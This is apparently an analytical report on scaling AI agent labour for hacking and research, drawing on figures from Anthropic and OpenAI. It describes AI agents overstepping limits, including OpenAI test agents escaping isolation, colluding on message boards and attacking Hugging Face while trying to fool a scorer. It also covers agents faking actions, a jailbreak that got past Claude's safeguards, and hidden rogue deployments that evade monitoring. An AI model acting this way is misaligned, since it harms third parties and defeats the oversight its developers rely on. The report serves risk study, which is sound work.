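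The cheapest model may not be the best value. The $1 million would pay for 840,000 runs of DeepSeek V4-Pro, but its average run did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5's, so all 840,000 might fail.

### Token throughput instead of hackers

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan predicted that the limit on a state or criminal group will soon be its "token throughput over time, and not the number of hackers they employ".

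He based this on an experiment with exploits, which are programs that use a flaw in other software to make it do something it shouldn't. The agents had to exploit a previously unknown flaw that one of his agents had found in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. Heelan set six goals of varying difficulty and gave each agent ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 with Opus 4.5. The agents wrote more than 40 working exploits. GPT-5.2 achieved all six goals and Opus 4.5 achieved four. For the hardest goal, GPT-5.2 used 50 million tokens and took just over three hours. This cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other copies that Heelan was running on it at the same time. At that pace, a 100-million-token run on "The Last Ones" would take a little over six hours, about a third of the human time.

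Heelan thinks that tokens can replace people when an agent can search for a solution without human help and can check quickly and accurately whether it has found one. Writing exploits meets both conditions. The AISI results on short exercises fit his claim, because success kept rising with the token budget for every model tested.

The same results also show that the model's skill matters as well as throughput. With the same 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of "The Last Ones" and Mythos Preview more than two thirds. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved more of the short exercises, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests of hacking skill, mostly in writing exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. A group with a weaker model would have trouble making up the difference with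 more chips, so Heelan's claim seems most plausible when the groups being compared have equally good models.

Spending may matter more for finding flaws than for writing exploits. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, 21 large organisations disclosed 262 percent more serious flaws in May 2026 than the 2025 average. Epoch AI notes that spending may explain the rise as much as the model's skill does, because Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use at the same time, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

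The gains were much smaller in software that others had already searched for flaws. Developers had repeatedly checked curl, a widely used program for transferring data, with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. An attacker would probably gain less from the same number of tokens when the software's owners have already done extensive searches of the same kind.

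### Defenders who can end an attack

Heelan thinks his experiments provide less information about network intrusions, like the one simulated in "The Last Ones", than about writing exploits, although he expects that agents will eventually carry out intrusions too. An exploit writer can fail a thousand times in private and use only the version that works, but an intruder has to make some attempts in the real network, where one wrong action can alert the defenders and end the operation. Heelan suggests watching whether companies manage to automate the work of the engineers who keep large computer systems running, since those engineers can also make mistakes they can't undo.

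AISI's simulations have nobody watching the network and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they show that more tokens help an intruder who can make mistakes freely. The ten runs of each test also faced the same untouched network. In a real company, defenders might respond to a failed first attempt by changing passwords and fixing flaws, which would make a second attempt less likely to succeed than the repeated-attempts formula implies.

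Tests that include some defences have produced weaker results. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) covers eight simulated company networks with 156 machines. Its agents completed some of the attacks, but their results varied from run to run, and the agents triggered decoys and left warning signs when the networks were defended. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's newest model scored 100 percent on short network-attack exercises but only 52 percent on avoiding detection, compared with 94 and 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra didn't succeed against any fully hardened target.

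The simulated networks are also easier than real ones because experts built them with a chain of weaknesses leading to the goal. A real network may have no such path, or none that the model can find. Heelan considers exercises with artificial or old flaws a poor guide to attacks on well-defended software, and asks AI companies to report how many billions of tokens they have used attacking real programs, even if they found nothing.

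AISI told the models to attack and gave them the access they needed. Someone using a commercial model would also have to get past the developer's refusals and monitoring, which could raise the cost of each run or stop it. Refusals and monitoring are less of an obstacle with downloadable models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but complied after AISI asked again a few times. OpenAI reports that in a July test on three connected simulations, AISI recorded 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol, in which agents went beyond the permitted scope despite instructions to stay within it.

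If an attacker used all its copies against one company, the first alarm could spoil the attempt for every copy. If each copy attacked a different company, the attacker would lose only one target per alarm, unless the victims warned one another in time for the others to respond.

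## Large numbers of agents in authorised work

AI companies already run tens of thousands of agents on their own research and engineering. These agents do authorised work on real tasks, so they give a better idea than a simulation of how much a large workforce gets done. But the companies compile nearly all the figures themselves. The main exception is an outside review of Anthropic by METR.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

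In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Anthropic reported this count in a September blog post, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes.

Thirty thousand agents running around the clock work 720,000 agent-hours a day, or 90,000 eight-hour shifts. That is about 1 percent of the token-based estimate of 8.7 million workers for Anthropic's inference chips, most of which presumably serve customers.

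The 90,000 shifts are probably an upper bound on the human work these agents did. The conversion assumes that every agent is always busy, but an agent may have to wait for a test or an experiment to finish. Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that agents wait a lot. The company screened more than a billion agent decisions in August, or about 45 per agent-hour. That is one every 80 seconds, enough time for a model running at 50 tokens a second to write 4,000 tokens. The count also includes hours that agents spent repeating one another's work or failing at tasks.

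Based on Epoch AI's range for GPT-5, an agent that generated 50 tokens a second without ever waiting would do between 11 and 108 minutes of human work in an hour, so it could do more than a person. The bound therefore holds only if the average agent, counting waits and failures, does no more work in an hour than a person does. The bound also covers only one platform, so Anthropic's total was presumably higher.

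In its post, Anthropic also rated how much of the work the agents did themselves, using a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, an AI system does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI research and development at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. It put more than 90 percent at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

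Anthropic based these ratings on its own work records, including Slack messages. The ratings describe how people and agents shared the work, so the 26 percent does not mean Claude produced a quarter of the company's results.

### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) defines an agent-workday as eight hours of an agent running. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person at work. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time.

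OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, agents were doing 5.7 workdays of work per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5. On a five-day week, that comes to about 8 agent-workdays per human workday. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over a tenth ran at least 16.

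| | Mid-August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 | about 8 (calculated) |
| Median researcher's use per day, at list prices | over $600 | $2,400 |
| 90th-percentile researcher's use per day, at list prices | over $7,000 | $23,000 |

A heavy user consuming $23,000 of computing a day would use $8.4 million worth in a year, close to the $10 million that RAND allots to a state operation with 100 people. OpenAI pays less than list price to use its own models, but an outsider would have to pay the full price.

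These agents also look expensive by the hour. If a tenth of researchers use at least $23,000 a day and the next 40 percent at least $2,400, the average is at least $3,260 a day. Dividing that by 5.7 agent-workdays gives at least $71 an hour, or $51 if the spending figures cover only working days. Anthropic's alignment experiment cost $22 an agent-hour, and Epoch AI assumed that an engineer might charge $50 to $100 an hour. OpenAI's researchers, who don't pay for the agents themselves, evidently think they are worth using at this rate.

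Better models seem to attract more use. Willison (2026) reads OpenAI's chart of median spending as flat at around $150 a day into July, then climbing steeply to $600. He guesses that spending rose because staff had gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

### How often the agents need help

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. In the six months before the September post, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group.

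The November figures count only tasks that agents completed without help. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13 percent. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the models' ability may account for only part of the rise.

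Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded unaided at 79 percent of assignments to monitor a training run, but at 25 percent of assignments to write code for the systems that serve models to users. A person can leave an agent monitoring a training run overnight but would have to check its serving code closely, because work that looks finished can still need substantial correction.

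OpenAI's agents could be working eight times as many hours as its researchers without getting eight times as much done, because the hours count whether or not the task succeeds. The hours also include time an agent spends going in the wrong direction before somebody notices.

### Two large software projects

Output is easier to judge in single projects, because there is a finished product to examine. In July 2026 one engineer used about 50 agent workflows to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. The project covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. To check them all, an engineer working eight hours a day would have had to read about 100 lines a minute, so the project must have relied mostly on automated tests and other agents for checking.

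Porting a program suits agents well because the old program shows what the new one should do, and its files already divide the work into parts. The agents in Zhan and colleagues' experiment couldn't read the original code, which may partly explain why 1,024 of them still failed nearly half the tests on pandoc.

In February 2026, Anthropic used agents working in parallel to build a C compiler, which translates code that people can read into instructions that a chip can carry out. A compiler is easy to check automatically, by compiling existing C programs and testing whether they run correctly.

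Both projects show that one person can direct a large amount of programming when a computer can check the work. They are also favourable examples, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and so had a commercial interest in both succeeding. Companies also rarely publicise the projects that their agents abandon. Line counts are a poor measure of value here, since a port is meant to reproduce what a program already does.

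### How much faster the research goes

If 30,000 agents did the work of tens of thousands of extra researchers, Anthropic's models should be improving much faster than before. Anthropic watches for a threshold that Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one.

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety report released with the model, Anthropic found no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. It did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

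METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and published its findings in November. Its central estimate is that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark result behind this estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

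METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If progress runs at twice the old rate, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, making the AI-attributable rate about 1.8 times the old one. That is just below Anthropic's threshold, so METR's estimate and the system card are compatible, but both are too close to the threshold to settle whether it has been crossed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that the factor was not yet 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the same report.

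Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

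The pace of OpenAI's overall progress has changed less. OpenAI measures its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. iXBT reports that the score has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for leading models since late 2024. That is 17 percent faster, while agent time per researcher grew elevenfold. The comparison is loose because most of the growth in agent use came after May 2026 and may not have affected finished models yet.

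### What employees believe

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls. Those using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

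Anthropic and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, disagree about how much individual productivity gains speed up overall progress. When employees reported a fourfold gain from Mythos, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that it would take only about a fivefold increase in the speed at which everyone works. If so, a real twelvefold gain should have more than doubled the rate of progress. Since METR found only about a doubling, the staff probably overestimate their gains, or the bottlenecks are tighter than Redwood Research supposes.

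Controlled studies give some reason to doubt the self-reports. When METR timed experienced open-source programmers in early 2025, tasks took 19 percent longer with AI than without it. In a later round, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18 percent for returning programmers and 4 percent for new recruits, though both intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher among the programmers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment. The studies predate the models behind the twelvefold claim, so they don't refute it, but newer models alone can't easily explain the gap between 4 or 18 percent and twelvefold.

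### Review and release

Some of the missing output is held up in human review after the agents finish. Anthropic's engineers now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the company's new bottleneck. An engineer who spent an hour a day on review in 2024 would need eight hours a day to review eight times as much code at the same pace. The company can let agents do more of the reviewing, but then nobody may notice the mistakes that the writing and reviewing agents share.

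Anthropic's monitoring software flags roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated checks and passes about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, to people for review.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a similar gap among software developers more widely. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases, the finished versions that users can install, by only 30 percent. Applying Amdahl's law to these figures gives a rough estimate that coding is 36 percent of the work of a release, in which case even instant coding would raise releases by only 56 percent. The 180 percent is the top of the range, so for a typical developer coding could be a larger share and the maximum gain in releases could be higher.

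Agents have also barely sped up the work of choosing what to try in AI research. Very little of the text that OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some said they had developed ideas for the newer model together with Codex, the company's coding agent. Experiments also need chips, and OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

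An AI attacker would avoid some of these limits. Nobody would have to approve its code before it ran, and attack code that works once doesn't need to be easy to maintain. It would still have to choose targets, notice false results, and find the computing power for its tests. It would also have no people to step in when it went wrong, as OpenAI's agents do, so its success rate would be closer to the 35 percent that those agents achieve without help on tasks of four to eight hours. Even that may be optimistic, because researchers tend to give agents tasks they expect them to finish.

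## Incidents in which many instances acted against a target

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over three days. No person ordered the attack. Nobody at OpenAI stepped in, because the company did not discover its agents' part in the attack until a week after it had ended. In an earlier espionage campaign, which Anthropic detected in September 2025, a human group used many instances of Claude to do most of the work.

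### The test that the agents were taking

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of hidden text, called a flag. According to METR, about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release it. The company had also turned off the safeguards it uses in its public products so it could measure the models' full abilities. METR did not examine whether those safeguards would have prevented the attack, but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

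ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs cannot be broken into with the specified flaw. Agents were told that using any other route would count as failure, so an agent with an impossible task could only give up or cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but the agents got around both restrictions.

The first warnings came in May, when agents in training began leaving messages for one another. A team at OpenAI saw one of them doing so late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using an internal service as a message board, but let the run continue. On 4 July heavy agent traffic brought down the service. OpenAI fixed the weakness it found, started again with an empty copy of the service, and resumed hacking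 tests on 7 July. The leaders of incident response did not yet know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some of the signals could have led it to respond earlier.

### From one request for help to 700 attackers

The main message board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked any other agents for ideas. The times below are in UTC, and METR reconstructed some of them from the agents' records.

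| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent starts the message board |
| 9 July, about 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages |
| 9 July, morning | A second agent with the same task and a larger budget takes over as the main organiser |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet |
| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose data that it should have kept private |
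| 11 July, about 12:00 | Hundreds of agents switch to the attack |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents, including the main organisers of the attack, stop running at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July |

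Much of the effort rested on a mistaken belief about how the agents would be scored. METR found that within four hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and each could have submitted its flag and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded from it that an automated scorer would also read the record of each run and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. METR understands that OpenAI never set up such a check, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that did not exist. Copies of one model are more prone to such correlated failures than a human team, though a human team might also have misread the paper.

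The agents turned to Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked. This was a side project at first, but the attack spread quickly after one agent obtained private data from a server and another reproduced the result and posted it. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90 percent of them soon joined, although some may have taken part only briefly. Agents new to the board joined almost at once.

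The agents got private data out of Hugging Face about 54 hours after the founding of the board, and took another 11 hours to run commands on one of its servers. Less than 13 hours after that, by OpenAI's account, they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

### How the agents divided the work

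The second organiser, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a number that OpenAI has redacted, never had full control. METR estimates that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active. It asked other agents to work on three ways of deceiving the scorer: altering the program under attack, falsifying the record of a run and interfering with the grading. The agents it chose often passed parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received an assignment that could be traced to this organiser.

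Other agents organised the attack on Hugging Face itself and assigned members of the group to separate "lanes". But when METR had a model classify why 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour had done so, an assignment or the division of labour was a factor for only 25. Most saw the results on the board and found something to do.

A shared board avoids the many separate conversations that Brooks's law predicts. The 1,200 agents could have formed about 720,000 pairs, but they sent only about 70,000 messages and files, or about 58 each. METR sorted the messages by wording and found that about 37,000 shared information or ideas, 19,000 were questions or requests, and fewer than 4,000 dealt with assigning, pausing or cancelling work.

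The agents invented rules as they needed them, which let an agent ask others to hold off, veto a proposal or claim ownership of a shared resource. Agents set up personal mailboxes when the main list grew too long to read, and METR thinks two agents may have had this idea independently. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 began signing their messages cryptographically.

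These rules worked unevenly. In one team, the agent responsible for a shared file disappeared. A teammate announced that it would replace the file, waited for objections, and then replaced it. When the owner returned, it thanked the teammate. Another agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan before going ahead. Some agents found that someone had overwritten their work despite a request to hold off. About 23 percent of the files that METR identified on the board were incomplete or corrupted.

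Some projects depended on agents that were willing to fail. An agent near the end of its budget could try an experiment that would probably ruin its own run, and the others would learn from the result. Recruiters looked for such volunteers and sometimes pressed them hard. When one agent hesitated, another told it that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would help hundreds. The hesitant agent apparently agreed, though METR could not confirm that it ran the experiment. People in a criminal group would rarely volunteer on these terms, because they would gain nothing.

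The group's work also stayed on the board after individual agents had stopped. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. During the cleanup, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts its models had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages.

### How many of the 700 were useful

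The decisive steps seem to have come from far fewer than 700 agents, though METR doesn't say how many contributed something useful. One agent found the credentials and the first way to extract private data. Another was the first to run commands on a server, and then became an organiser. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and it identified eleven agents as the most important organisers of the attack. METR also weighted the messages by how much they changed what their readers did next, and found the weight highly concentrated.

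The other agents may also have contributed. OpenAI attributes several later steps to separate agents, some of which reused credentials that others had posted, and a large group can follow many leads at once. But some of the work was repeated. One GPT-5.6 agent reproduced an existing attack on a different server and got no further because Hugging Face's systems denied its attempts to reach more of the network.

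METR found nothing that the attack achieved toward the agents' own goal. The agents never discovered a general way to deceive the scorer during the period METR studied. METR says it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. It is more confident about the board's other projects. It thinks even a very long-running single agent of similar ability could not have completed some of them, because they needed experiments that ended the run of the agent performing them.

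The records give an upper bound on the effort. Just under 21 hours passed between the first disclosure of private data and the point when many agents stopped. If all 700 had worked throughout, they would have spent about 14,600 agent-hours. RAND's ten-person criminal syndicate, at 2,000 hours a year each, would need nearly nine months to work as many hours. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic paid for its alignment agents, the agent-hours would cost about $320,000. The real effort was smaller, because many agents joined late, and an hour spent duplicating another agent's attempt accomplishes less than an hour of a skilled hacker's work.

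METR's evidence also has limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of it. Their analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and METR warns that the agents may have made the attackers look more impressive and better coordinated than they were. At least 7 percent of the transcripts also contained actions that the attacking agents had faked, although every case METR found was a small test.

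OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that METR looked only at events up to 13 July, so it did not examine the later activity inside OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report, but METR states that the removals did not affect its conclusions, except in cases it marks in the text.

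### Why they joined, and why a few did not

METR read the transcripts and found strong evidence that agents often recognised, in the reasoning they wrote before acting, that the attack went beyond their task. One noted that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then continued: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Early press coverage had described the agents as looking for answers to the test. METR's findings contradict Fortune's (2026) earlier suggestion, made in July, that they might not have considered this cheating.

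METR concludes that most agents took part in the attack to learn how the scorer worked. Among the 100 agents whose reasons it classified, this was the main motive for about 60, while about 30 mainly wanted to find answers or other agents' records. These motives are hard to separate because another agent's record could reveal both the answers and how the scorer worked. Twenty-one of the 100 also mentioned helping their peers or strengthening the group. Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help them, and some acted for the group even though this lowered their own scores.

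OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the great majority never found the board. About 500 of the agents that found it took no part in the attack. METR does not explain why in each case, but many had probably finished before 11 July, since nearly all the agents active on the board at the height of the attack took part.

Deliberate refusals were very rare. METR describes one agent that identified the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. Another declined to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines on ethical grounds, but went on using the stolen credentials. A third proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it on the grounds that it would deceive a real person.

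None of the agents warned a human. METR's search found between three and six that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, others saw no way to do it, and some raised the matter on the message board instead, treating the other agents as the authority.

### An espionage campaign with people in charge

People directed the other well-known case from beginning to end. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.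 The group got past Claude's safety training by pretending to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. It succeeded against a small number of its targets.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, such as whether to move from one stage to the next. If each of the 30 targets counts as a campaign, people made about 120 to 180 critical decisions in total. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, a rate no human team could match.

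The 80 to 90 percent figure probably overstates how much human labour Claude saved. Taken as a share of labour, it would mean that each person in the group accomplished as much as five to ten people working without Claude. The saving in human time depends on how Anthropic measured the work, because an automated scan can involve thousands of requests and little skill, while choosing a target is a single decision that takes a good deal of judgement. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude, not any preparation or analysis that people did elsewhere.

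Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery. The operators had to check its claims before relying on them, which used up some of the time it saved. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

GTG-1002 is therefore evidence of how much labour AI can save a human group, but not that an AI system can choose and pursue a target by itself. The Hugging Face agents did choose and pursue a target by themselves, though they used their developer's computing power and their goal came from a test.

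### Rare behaviour across many runs

A larger workforce gets more done, but unusual behaviour is also more likely to appear somewhere in it. The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, applies here too, where p is the chance that a single run does something harmful and k is the number of runs. Suppose a model goes badly wrong in one run out of 10,000. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026. Over that many runs, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 95 percent, and the expected number of such runs is three.

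| Chance per run | 122 runs | 30,000 runs | 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 71% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 3% | 63% |

A test of ordinary size would almost certainly miss a tendency that is almost certain to appear when a company runs the model at scale. The first column uses 122 runs because AISI recorded unsanctioned actions by agents in 10 of 122 runs in August 2026, or about 8 percent (95 percent interval roughly 4 to 15 percent). At that rate, there is a 92 percent chance of at least one such action in 30 runs. The rate applies to AISI's tests and not to everyday use, but it shows that some unwanted behaviour is common enough to appear in a small number of runs.

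The formula assumes that runs are independent, but those of the Hugging Face agents were not. The agents' tendency to communicate was also not rare. Another group had started a separate board about five hours before the main one, and OpenAI notes that it had trained the research model during a period when agents could already leave messages for one another. More importantly, the agents influenced one another's behaviour. If each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of misbehaving and runs are isolated, about three out of 30,000 will misbehave. If those three can reach and persuade the others, as the first attackers did, the number could grow to hundreds within a day. Keeping agents apart therefore limits the harm a rare tendency can do, even if it can't stop the tendency from appearing.

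With more agents, rare good behaviour should also be more likely to occur at least once. In a human conspiracy of 1,200 people, somebody would probably talk. If each of the 1,200 agents had even an independent one in 400 chance of alerting a person, there would have been a 95 percent chance that at least one did. None did, which suggests that each agent's chance was lower under the test conditions, or that the agents influenced one another. Some of them saw no way to report anything, so a clear channel to a human might have changed the result.

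## How much computing power an AI acting on its own could direct

OpenAI's inference chips could do the work of about 13 million people at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's conversion. But an AI system pursuing its own aim would have only the computing power it could gather. It might use instances that people have already started, spare machines inside its developer's systems, or rented or stolen chips elsewhere.

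### Instances that people have already started

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working on one platform in August 2026. If they all pursued the same goal, they would amount to 90,000 eight-hour shifts a day, but copies count as one actor only if they share a goal and can coordinate.

Instances of a model share weights, so they share tendencies, but each takes its goal mostly from its own instructions. An instance fixing a bug and one tuning a training run have no common project unless the model also has a lasting goal of its own. When METR looked for such goals in the spring, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task, or to appear to finish it (*Progress Report*, 2026). METR knew of no agent that had taken an extreme step to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

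*Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video transcript from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a typical case. Someone told Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, but the account it was meant to use turned out to have no credit left. Opus searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. Nobody had given it this computing power, but it needed the power only until its task was done.

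Even a short-lived aim can unite many instances if they all meet the same obstacle. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were all taking the same test and worrying about the same imaginary scorer. A common aim is therefore most likely to appear in tests and training runs, because a company gives thousands of instances the same kind of problem there, while its everyday work is more varied.

Instances also need a way to communicate, such as the message boards OpenAI's agents used. Without one, copies of a model might still misbehave in the same way, but they couldn't divide the work, so a thousand instances starting the same attack would all repeat the same first hour.

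At most a few percent of the agents that OpenAI launched joined the attack, but agents could contribute without abandoning their assigned work. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents gave 1 percent of its time to a shared project, the project would get 7,200 agent-hours a day, or 900 eight-hour shifts, close to the headcount of RAND's highest level. At the rate of decisions that Anthropic's monitoring figures imply, each agent would contribute only about eleven decisions a day, and most of those would probably go toward finding out what the other agents had done.

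### Hidden instances on a developer's machines

An AI system with access to its developer's computers could also start instances of its own. METR judged in the spring that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments this way. The *Progress Report* states that agents could not have hidden a deployment "of significant scale" from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

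80,000 Hours reports that a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic, playing the part of a hostile Claude, found that a cloud setup able to run about one copy of a leading model could go unnoticed. It also reports that METR thought an agent could generally take roughly as much computing power as the employee it was working for could use. The researcher expected that if Claude did anything substantial, Anthropic would catch it within days, or at most weeks, because substantial work takes many actions.

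"One copy" can mean a single running instance or all the instances that run from one set of weights. A single instance that writes 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million tokens a day, which is the work of between half a person and five people at GPT-5's rate of token use. Hardware that can hold a leading model can usually serve many instances at once. A server with eight H100s does the work of about 117 people by Epoch AI's ratio of about 15 workers per chip.

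An employee's computing allowance gives similar numbers. Anthropic paid $22 an hour for its alignment agents. At that rate, the $2,400 of computing that OpenAI's median researcher used each day in October 2026 buys about 14 eight-hour shifts of agent work, and the 90th-percentile researcher's $23,000 buys about 130. A hidden deployment also becomes harder to spot as ordinary use grows. An extra $2,400 a day would have multiplied the median researcher's spending by five in August, when it was about $600, but would only have doubled it in October.

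The weights are better protected than the chips. As of May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic required two people to approve any access to the weights, and Google DeepMind planned the same rule. A hidden deployment at those companies would therefore have to call the model through a service the company controls, or run a weaker model that anyone can download.

METR's agreement with the companies limits how much outsiders can conclude from its assessment. Companies could withdraw silently until they approved the use of their private information, and they could remove details that METR did not think important to its conclusions. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor relevant to the main question. It stands by its conclusions despite these concessions.

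The assessment also predates the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that an active investigation can start late. The attack is consistent with METR's finding about such investigations, because OpenAI was not yet conducting one.

The best independent estimate of how large a hidden deployment could be is still from the spring. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026 but had not published it by early December. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October but was narrower. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report and called their review "relatively lightweight".

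### The smallest set of chips that can hold a model

Outside its developer's systems, an AI system would need a copy of some model's weights and enough chip memory to hold them. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. The minimum in the table assumes 8 bits per weight, so each billion weights takes up one gigabyte. The rent assumes Erdil's figure of $2 an hour per H100, or $17,520 a year.

| Weights in the model | H100s needed to hold them | Rent per year | Separate sets that 10,000 H100s could hold |
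|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 1 | $17,500 | 10,000 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3 70B) | 1 | $17,500 | 10,000 |
| 1 trillion | 13 | $228,000 | 769 |
| 10 trillion (AI 2027's model for early 2027) | 125 | $2.2 million | 80 |

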